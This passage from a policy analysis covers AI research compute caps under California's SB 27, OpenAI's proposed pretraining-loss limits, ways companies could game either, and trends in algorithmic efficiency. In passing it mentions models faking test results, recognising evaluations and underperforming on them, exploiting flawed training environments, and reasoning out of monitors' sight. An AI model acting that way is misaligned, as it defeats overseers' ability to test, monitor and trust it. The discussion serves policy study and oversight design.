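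The random sample of 30 projects would help with the second problem. If 10% of the compute outside the capabilities category was really capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 1% was mislabelled, the chance would be 26% for one report but more than 99.9% over a year of fortnightly reports. Someone would still have to recognise from the project's description that it was mislabelled.

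Customer work is a bigger gap, because the 30 descriptions cover only projects, and customers use about half of the compute in the "after" example. The log normally includes transcripts of customers' questions and the model's answers, but some customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps no record of their data. An auditor would have to classify that work without reading it.

A cruder check is to subtract a company's customer compute from its total and treat the rest as research. The June essay suggests this for catching mistakes, but notes that a company trying to evade a cap could label research as customer work. The subtraction would then give the same false research figure that the company reported.

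### Converting different chips into one unit

A company can also change its reported research share without moving any jobs, by changing how it compares its chips. Suppose it uses 100,000 older chips for research and 100,000 newer ones to serve customers. On paper, each newer chip is worth 2.5 older ones, but in practice it does only 1.5 times as much work. The company's research share is about 29% using the first ratio and 40% using the second.

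| How the company counts | Research | Customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Ratings on paper | 100,000 | 250,000 | 29% |
| Work done in practice | 100,000 | 150,000 | 40% |

With a cap of 30%, this company's reported research share would comply, but its actual share would exceed the cap by a third. With a cap of 15%, the company would have to move 47,500 of the older chips from research to customers. Its reported share would then be exactly 15%, while its actual share would be 21%. The conversion alone would therefore add six percentage points of error, as much as Dean and Larsen's 6% if they mean percentage points.

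The example's on-paper rating of 2.5 is realistic, since by Epoch AI's figures one GB200 equals about 2.5 H100s in top speed. The 1.5 is invented, but ratings based on top speed do leave out memory and networking.

The practical figure may not always be the right one. A newer chip might be worth 1.5 older ones for answering customers and 2.5 for training. If the aim is to measure how much potential research the company has given up, the training ratio is more relevant, and 29% would be the better figure. Whichever purpose a regulator chooses, it needs to apply one table of ratios to every company. Publishing each company's own ratios, as Dean and Larsen propose, would let outsiders spot an implausible number, but companies would still choose their own ratios.

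SB 27 counts operations instead of weighted chip time, and Lifland and colleagues say it lets each developer decide how to measure them. They call this gameable because a developer could choose the method and assign its chips to get the lowest research share. They also consider it unfair because a developer with many kinds of chips has more ways to do this than a developer with only one kind.

Research's share of compute can vary greatly with the method of measurement. For example, a developer might have two equal groups of identical chips, one training models at 40% of top speed and the other generating text at 10%. Training, the research use, is then half of the total when measured by the chips' capacity but 80% when measured by the operations they performed.

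The June essay nevertheless favors counting operations across all activities, including failed runs, arguing that chip-hours and spending are easier to manipulate. This is compatible with Lifland and colleagues' criticism, since a regulator could require every developer to count operations the same way.

### What SB 27 would require

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Lifland and colleagues published a detailed analysis within two days. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, though much of their analysis is critical.

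| Subject | SB 27 as introduced |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Research cap | A maximum share of compute for frontier AI research, with the percentage left blank |
| Deployment lag | A waiting period before a developer may use a new model for its own AI research, with the length left blank |
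| Start of both limits | 1 April 2027 |
| Independent verification | From 1 October 2028 |
| Penalties | Court orders, and fines of up to $1 million or a blank percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day |

The $1 billion includes compute and staff pay. The capped research includes training, experiments and running AI agents that assist with either.

The waiting period starts when the developer last changes a model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train and evaluate the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its own designs or training methods. The public could therefore have access to a new model for months before its developer could use it to help build the next one.

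Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide compute among research, reducing risk and serving customers, according to Newsweek. The reports would also cover the models' abilities and staff surveys on how much AI speeds up the company's work.

California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). From July 2027, the office could also slow AI progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Becker told reporters that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving AI companies, which he did not name, and that the cost of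 the independent checks was still undecided.

The bill's effect will depend largely on the percentage, which is still blank. A cap of 60% would change nothing for a company that uses half of its compute for research, while a cap of 15% would force it to move more than two-thirds of that research compute to other uses.

In early December, legislators had not begun to consider the bill. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. Legislators would then have less than three months to fill in the blanks and pass the bill before its first limits were due to start. The draft federal law that would override state rules on AI development could also block it.

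### Eighteen months without an audit

The research cap would take effect a year and a half before the reports had to be independently verified. Lifland and colleagues add that the regulator would have no power to audit companies in the meantime. California would rely on each company's own figures, as it already does for SB 53's threshold. But companies would have a stronger reason to understate their research compute, because doing so could give them an advantage over competitors that obeyed the law.

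That period may also be the most important one. Judging by their median forecasts, Lifland and his co-authors expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the first independent check would come more than nine months too late. Slower progress would make the delay matter less and give auditors time to practise.

A fine of $1 million a day could be small for companies of this size. By Josh You's figures, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $109 million a day between July and September 2026, so the fine would add less than 1% to that cost. The revenue-based fine could be much larger. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, even 0.1% would be $50 million a day. Only the Attorney General could bring a case, and the bill has no criminal penalties.

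### Safety work that improves AI

Much research makes AI both safer and more capable. For instance, a method that stops a coding agent from faking its test results makes the agent less deceptive and better at programming. Companies could label such work as safety research to stay under a cap.

Like Westover and Sheffield, Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains through research the cap doesn't cover. Counting such work under the cap would make useful safety projects compete with ordinary product research for research compute, and a company that was short of it might well cut the safety projects first.

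To deal with the overlap, the AI Futures Project's August proposal would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they did with their safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute to make its AI more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging the work's purpose.

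This could also make the safety research worse. A company might keep its best models and code out of the experiments to avoid exposing them, and researchers might then learn little about the systems that matter. The group suggested starting at about 5% of compute, which is little enough to tolerate if companies wasted or misused it, and rising to around 25% if the arrangement worked.

### Research that moves elsewhere

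SB 27 covers only the largest developers, so research could move to smaller ones. Lifland and colleagues point out that a startup could immediately use a leading company's newest model for AI research. The work would fall under neither the leading company's cap nor its waiting period, and the results might reach that company through a purchase, a partnership or a published paper.

In its August plan, the AI Futures Project wanted companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data from others or train on their customers' data. Under the November proposal, a company may train on customer data if it counts the computing as capabilities work. Neither rule would stop a startup from selling a better algorithm. According to the June essay, a company could also split itself into several legal entities, each below the limit, so a regulator would need to count related entities together.

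Companies could also do their research with smaller models. Both of SB 27's limits apply only to work involving models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a developer could use it for research as soon as it was trained. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are already improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to beat the larger, months-old model that the waiting period would allow. They list this exemption as one of their two main concerns about the bill and want legislators to remove or revise it.

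The same threshold also affects which companies the cap covers, because the $1 billion test counts only spending on research with models above 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company spent $3 billion on research, but only $900 million of it on models that large, it would not be subject to the cap.

Removing the exemption would close both gaps, but the largest developers would then have to count research on every small model they own, including narrow ones such as those that transcribe speech. Universities and small companies would still be outside the law because of the spending test. This seems a reasonable burden if the cap is meant to slow the largest developers' progress, since many better algorithms come from small experiments.

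### Business secrets

Companies will object that the reports help their competitors. A sudden rise in a company's research share could reveal that a large training run had begun. Its customer share, combined with an outside estimate of its total compute, would indicate how much business it was handling. The auditor would see far more, including the code and data behind individual jobs.

Lifland replies that the figures can be verified without being published. He would like the public to see the shares, but considers only the auditor's check essential. The reports Dean and Larsen want published would contain percentages and a few project descriptions. None of those projects would be in capabilities research, where a company's most valuable secrets are. Anthropic has already published estimates of how much of its research compute goes to safety and to AI-driven research, so at least one company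 finds some disclosure tolerable.

A private audit would be enough for a regulator, but rivals deciding whether to slow down too would need to see at least the headline compute shares and have some reason to trust the auditor.

### Critics of a research cap

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, collected early reactions to SB 27, including support from several AI company employees. One exception, a well-known OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, liked other parts of the bill but worried about limits on the share of compute. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but writes that he would not have a year earlier, for fear of clumsy or overly aggressive enforcement. He now thinks the danger is urgent enough to accept that risk.

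Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more sceptical of the whole idea. He complains that people argue about "pacing" AI without knowing what it would involve, and he considers many of the available mechanisms flawed. But he expects governments to try it before long, and wants people to work out the details now so that officials don't adopt a bad version in a crisis. His argument supports testing the reports before attaching a cap to them, which the blank percentages in SB 27 would in principle allow.

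Others object to capping research before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research and encouraging companies to move resources elsewhere only if they cross one. IFP argues that slowing AI does real harm, such as delaying medical and scientific advances. A conditional rule would avoid that harm if the danger never appeared, but regulators would have to measure automation reliably and act very quickly. Lifland notes that conditional plans also need audited reports, to check that a company stopped after it crossed the threshold.

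The safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather restrict companies' internal use of new models than cap their research compute. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, reply that a cap is about as good or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period before companies can use new models internally has little effect until AI does most of the research, when its effect becomes large. The AI Futures Project had acknowledged in August that a constant cap gains most of its extra time early, when AI is less capable, although time would be more valuable later. SB 27's combination of the two limits is therefore a better design than either alone, provided legislators fix the exemption for smaller models.

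Gan's economic model raises a different doubt, which is that a minimum share of compute for safety might achieve most of what a research cap could. The model compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the main scenario, taking it from customers early on reduces the risk of catastrophe almost as much as the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research, with a difference of less than one percentage point. But the regulator in Gan's model must limit both the loss to customers and the delay to each new ability, which leaves little room for the long delay that the cap's supporters want.

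The most common objection to any American slowdown is that China would catch up. The June essay makes a similar objection about companies within one country, arguing that a cap holds back the leaders while others catch up. In August, the AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimated that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the more important American advantage is in compute, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. A research cap would leave those chips in place, and companies could return them to research if China came close. Still, by the AI Futures Project's estimates, a cap that delayed American companies by a year would use up much of their margin.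 The government would also have to notice China's progress in time to lift the cap.

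## OpenAI's proposal to limit models by prediction error

SB 27 would cap the compute a company uses for research, whatever the research produces. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested instead limiting models according to how well they predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI companies could use prediction error to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Prediction error is the main alternative to compute as a basis for commitments because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train, even if the number of operations stays the same.

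### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a text. To test the result, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of "I really like chocolate", where the developer would look up the probability of "chocolate" after the first three words. Pretraining loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

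L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = eᴸ

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

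OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* call this a very good test because they know the code isn't available elsewhere, so a model can't have memorised it. GPT-4o, released in 2024, has a loss of 0.904. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

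### The proposed limits

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of the proposal. Pachocki expects models to gain further "transformative capabilities" when their loss falls to about 0.68–0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects current safety checks to become less reliable, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

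He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

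They would have little time to negotiate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates the 2026 rate of improvement. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and reach 0.68 in about four.

The proposal does not set a first limit or name anyone to judge whether developers have reached a milestone. A developer that wanted to continue would have a reason to declare its monitoring good enough. One commenter on Davidmanheim's post doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that going further is safe. To make this commitment credible, companies would need to test oversight as well as loss, and the oversight test seems harder to write.

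### Gains that an operation count misses

Suppose a developer discovers how to reach the same loss with half the compute. It could then train a better model under a cap on training compute, whereas a loss limit would hold it to the same level of prediction, so it would only save money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss a better guide than compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

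Anthropic has supplied strong evidence for this view. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

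This is a serious problem for California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model by that number. If McCandlish counted operations as the law does, most of the year's Claude models fall outside the definition. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. His argument is therefore much stronger against limits on single training runs than against limits on a company's total compute.

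Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it keeps improving after models score close to full marks on ordinary benchmarks.

### Ability gained after pretraining

Kaplan replied to the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

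As evidence, he compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
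| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measured loss on its own code, so the OpenAI and Claude losses are not comparable, although oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Among OpenAI's models, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed OpenAI to build GPT-5.2. Reasoning models, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

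Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how fast models would still improve under a loss limit. Among reasoning models with published weights, ECI scores at a given loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into later stages of training.

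Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss does not capture advances made after pretraining, and his proposal mentions "other measurements". The figures are a strong argument against using loss alone, but not against a rule that combines loss with another measure.

### Raising the loss without weakening the model

Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how quickly they lower the learning rate at the end of training, train the model partly for some goal other than predicting the next token, or format the training data differently from the test data. The finished model need not be weaker, because reinforcement learning could make up the difference. Customers would not notice, since they never use the raw pretrained model.

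A small change to a model can have a large effect on its loss. Suppose a model assigns 10% of its probability to tokens that never appear in the test. Every correct token then gets 0.9 times the probability it would otherwise get, so the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. That is almost the whole difference in loss between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a little further training might remove the fault.

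*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains the letter, yet it could be very capable. An auditor would spot that trick easily. To catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out hidden ability. Some cases would remain unclear, because a company might have good reasons to change its training objective.

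Davidmanheim thinks that pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, but agrees that sabotaging a model's performance on a particular dataset would be easy. Keeping the test text secret would make this difficult, but would be less effective against a change that raised the loss on all text.

### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan also worries that companies could obey the limit by training smaller, cheaper base models, then use much more reinforcement learning. They could even move some next-token prediction into that stage, where the limit would not apply.

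He considers this route more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring in one of them is flawed, training can teach the model to exploit the flaw. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Anthropic also compared four recent models in automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67. Kaplan treats the result as preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test and might have behaved better because of it. Four models from one company are weak evidence that better pretraining makes models safer.

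Letting loss fall also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but replies that better pretraining also improves the monitors. There is little evidence for his reply, and whether he is right matters to the whole dispute because Pachocki wants to wait until monitoring catches up.

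Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Progress might then jump when the limit ended. Lifland sees the same problem in delaying only large training runs. Larsen and colleagues say that a cap on research compute has a similar weakness, because companies could switch their chips back to research. They still support a loss limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but prefer other ways of slowing AI.

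### Capability scores and other measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track several other things alongside it:

- the finished model's general capability, using an index such as the ECI
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much people are still involved

He would combine these with outside evaluators working inside the companies and a waiting period before a company uses a new model for capabilities research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include both embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on self-improving AI.

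The ECI's advantage is that it reflects the effects of all stages of training. Its statistical method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the same results, so models need not be tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

The score depends on which benchmarks go into it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's own version gives Fable 5.1 a score of 174.6. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added many private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A limit of 170 would therefore allow Fable 5.1 under the public version and prohibit it under Anthropic's.

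Kaplan argues that capability scores are harder to manipulate than loss, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. That may not hold for a model that recognises tests, since it could underperform on them and still work normally for customers. Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this for capabilities relevant to AI research.

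### What a verifier would need

Measuring loss takes very little compute. Running a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens requires about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 14 hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. Agreeing on the test and getting access to the model are the difficult parts.

Companies would need a shared text and a common unit for measuring error. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide the text. Suppose one model splits a passage of 100 characters into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 40 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. Both have a total loss of 20, or 0.2 per character, so they predict the passage equally well despite their different losses per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit per token would be unfair to Anthropic. A limit per character would avoid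 this.

The verifier would then need the raw pretrained model, which companies seldom release, and the probabilities it gives to each token. The verifier would also need evidence that the finished product came from that model, and enough access to the code and data to look for manipulation. Embedded evaluators might get this access at an American company, but a rival government would be much less likely to grant it.

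Checking compute can begin outside the company, with satellite images, electricity records and chip sales. Loss leaves no such traces.

A verifier also can't test a model it doesn't know about. In December Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models, including one from November with a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for its best public model, Fable 5.2. Anyone who tested only public models in November would have missed the company's most advanced one.

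Anthropic chose to publish those figures, but a company or country breaking an agreement would hide its model. The weights of a trillion-parameter model can fit on a single disk, so searching for the model would be hopeless. The verifier would instead have to account for all the chips that could have trained it, as under a treaty cap on compute. This accounting would get harder as training became more efficient.

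## How prices and algorithms change what a unit of compute means

A fixed amount of compute gradually costs less as chips get cheaper, and it trains a more capable model as training methods improve. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which does not add to its training compute.

### The price of an operation

Epoch AI tracks the performance buyers get per dollar spent on AI chips. It divides the combined Total Processing Performance (the score used in American export rules) of the chips sold each quarter by their total price. From early 2023 to late 2025, performance per dollar rose about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. An older Epoch AI analysis found that price-performance for machine-learning GPUs doubled every 2.07 years, or rose about 40% a year.

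Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The trend is fitted to less than three years of data, so it depends heavily on that one change of chip generation. Still, price-performance rose 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters of the data, or about 40% a year, so 1.4-fold a year is a reasonable round figure.

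Buyers also pay very different prices for the same arithmetic. In early 2025, a dollar spent on the H20, the chip NVIDIA designed for China under the export rules, bought about a third as many operations as a dollar spent on the H100. Google got almost six times as many operations per dollar from its TPU v6e as a buyer got from the H100. This comparison favors Google because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not what a customer would pay.

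### Rising rents in 2026

Epoch AI's series covers purchases and ends in 2025. Many developers rent their chips, and some rental prices rose in 2026. According to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17% for the H100 and 21% for NVIDIA's newer B300, effective 1 October. It also raised its price for one type of server memory by 41%, during a shortage of memory chips.

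The rental price of an H100 depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual transactions with advertised prices in the same week of October. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so the choice of measure changes the estimated cost of a training run that size by millions of dollars.

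| H100 rental price | Per GPU-hour | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction index, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $19 million |
| Median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $25 million |
| Nebius on demand, before October | $3.85 | $27 million |
| Nebius on demand, from October | $4.50 | $32 million |

Moving to a newer chip slightly more than offset the increase at Nebius. The B200 costs $8.50 an hour there and has about 2.3 times the H100's top speed, so enough B200 time to match one H100 hour costs about $3.73. A customer who switched from H100s to B200s in October therefore paid about 3% less per operation than in September. Prices were still changing in late November, when EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85.

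This matters most for rules written in dollars. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. At the transaction price, $100 million rents enough H100 time for about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with about 4.0 × 10²⁵ at the advertised price. A threshold set in operations doesn't change with rental prices. Better algorithms still weaken it by letting developers do more with 10²⁵ FLOP, and higher rental prices don't offset that because they only change who can afford the compute.

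### Capability per operation

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the compute that old methods would need to match a new model, divided by the compute that the new model actually took:

efficiency gain = C(old methods) ÷ C(new methods)

The best-known estimate is in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 published language model results from 2012 to 2023, separating the effect of better methods from the effect of larger training runs. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their 95% range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or a gain of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year.

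In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a figure drawn from the work of Ho and colleagues. They trained small models with and without the period's main inventions, which accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions described in the literature added less than another tenfold, leaving most of the rise unexplained.

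Much of the answer was that some inventions help large models far more than small ones. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older neural network design, the transformer's advantage grew as they added compute. By extrapolating to larger training runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Developers can make that switch only once, so the average over those eleven years is an unreliable guide to the next three.

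In a more recent experiment, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a published text dataset, for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

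Patel and Han used only public methods, and companies may have better private ones. They also think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. In their view, better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, and an efficiency figure measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't capture that benefit.

The importance of data poses a problem for a treaty like MIRI's, which relies on restricting research into more efficient training. Someone who assembles a cleaner collection of web pages may not look like an AI researcher, and nobody can retrieve every copy of a collection that is already public.

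| Estimate | Period | Scale | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Mixed | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Small models | Less than 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Extrapolated to large models | 2.2-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9-fold |

Leading companies are also rumoured to improve their algorithmic efficiency tenfold a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how a company would arrive at such a number and why it might mislead. In his invented example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model, so the company calculates a gain of 3.3-fold. But part of that gain depends on the larger training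 run. If the company used the 2026 methods with the original 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5-fold.

Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, but the same correction applies to a compute cap. A developer under a cap can't train a larger model, so the relevant efficiency gain is the one at constant compute. Over three years, a gain of 3.3-fold a year compounds to 37-fold, and 2.5-fold a year compounds to 16-fold. The capabilities allowed under a low cap may also grow more slowly than those under a high one. MIRI's drafters assume that efficiency triples every year, which could be too fast for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if the most valuable inventions work best at larger scales.

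### What OpenAI's loss data adds

The newest evidence on efficiency is the pretraining loss record OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR, the evaluator where they work, has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

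Loss falls when a developer trains with more compute as well as when it trains more efficiently, and the published figures don't separate the two. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore does not mean that algorithms improve seven times as fast. Converting loss into compute also requires knowing how much loss falls for each tenfold increase in compute. A fall of 0.156 would be equivalent to 36 times as much compute if each tenfold increase lowered loss by 0.1, and to about 1,300 times as much if it lowered loss by 0.05.

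The acceleration may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated in that time at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

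Anthropic's figures give it some support, since its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is smaller than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If OpenAI was catching up, its long-run average is a better guide than its recent pace. Over the four years to November 2026, the two fitted lines give an average fall of about 0.047 a year, less than a third of the recent rate.

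The measurement is also in some doubt. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, though OpenAI admits that its test text is small. Techkoll adds that two broad indexes of capability, Epoch AI's and METR's own, show no matching break in early 2026. The loss data is therefore good reason to expect that efficiency may be rising faster than threefold a year, but it does not establish a new rate to write into law.

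### Three years of drift

The two trends combine simply. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year and price-performance by a factor of p, then after t years

work done by a fixed number of operations = aᵗ times the original

cost of a fixed capability = 1 ÷ (a × p)ᵗ of the original

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years 10²⁵ FLOP can do work that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. If the compute a dollar buys also grows 1.4-fold a year, training a model of a given ability then costs about 1/74 as much. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

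| Case | Algorithms, per year | Price-performance, per year | After three years, 10²⁵ FLOP does the work of | Cost of a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 3 | 1.4 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 1/74 |
| Epoch AI's recent hardware trend | 3 | 1.49 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 1/89 |
| Compute ends up 20% dearer | 3 | 0.94 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 1/23 |
| Patel and Han's small-scale rate | 1.9 | 1.49 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 1/22 |
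| Rumoured company rate | 10 | 1.49 | 10²⁸ | 1/3,300 |

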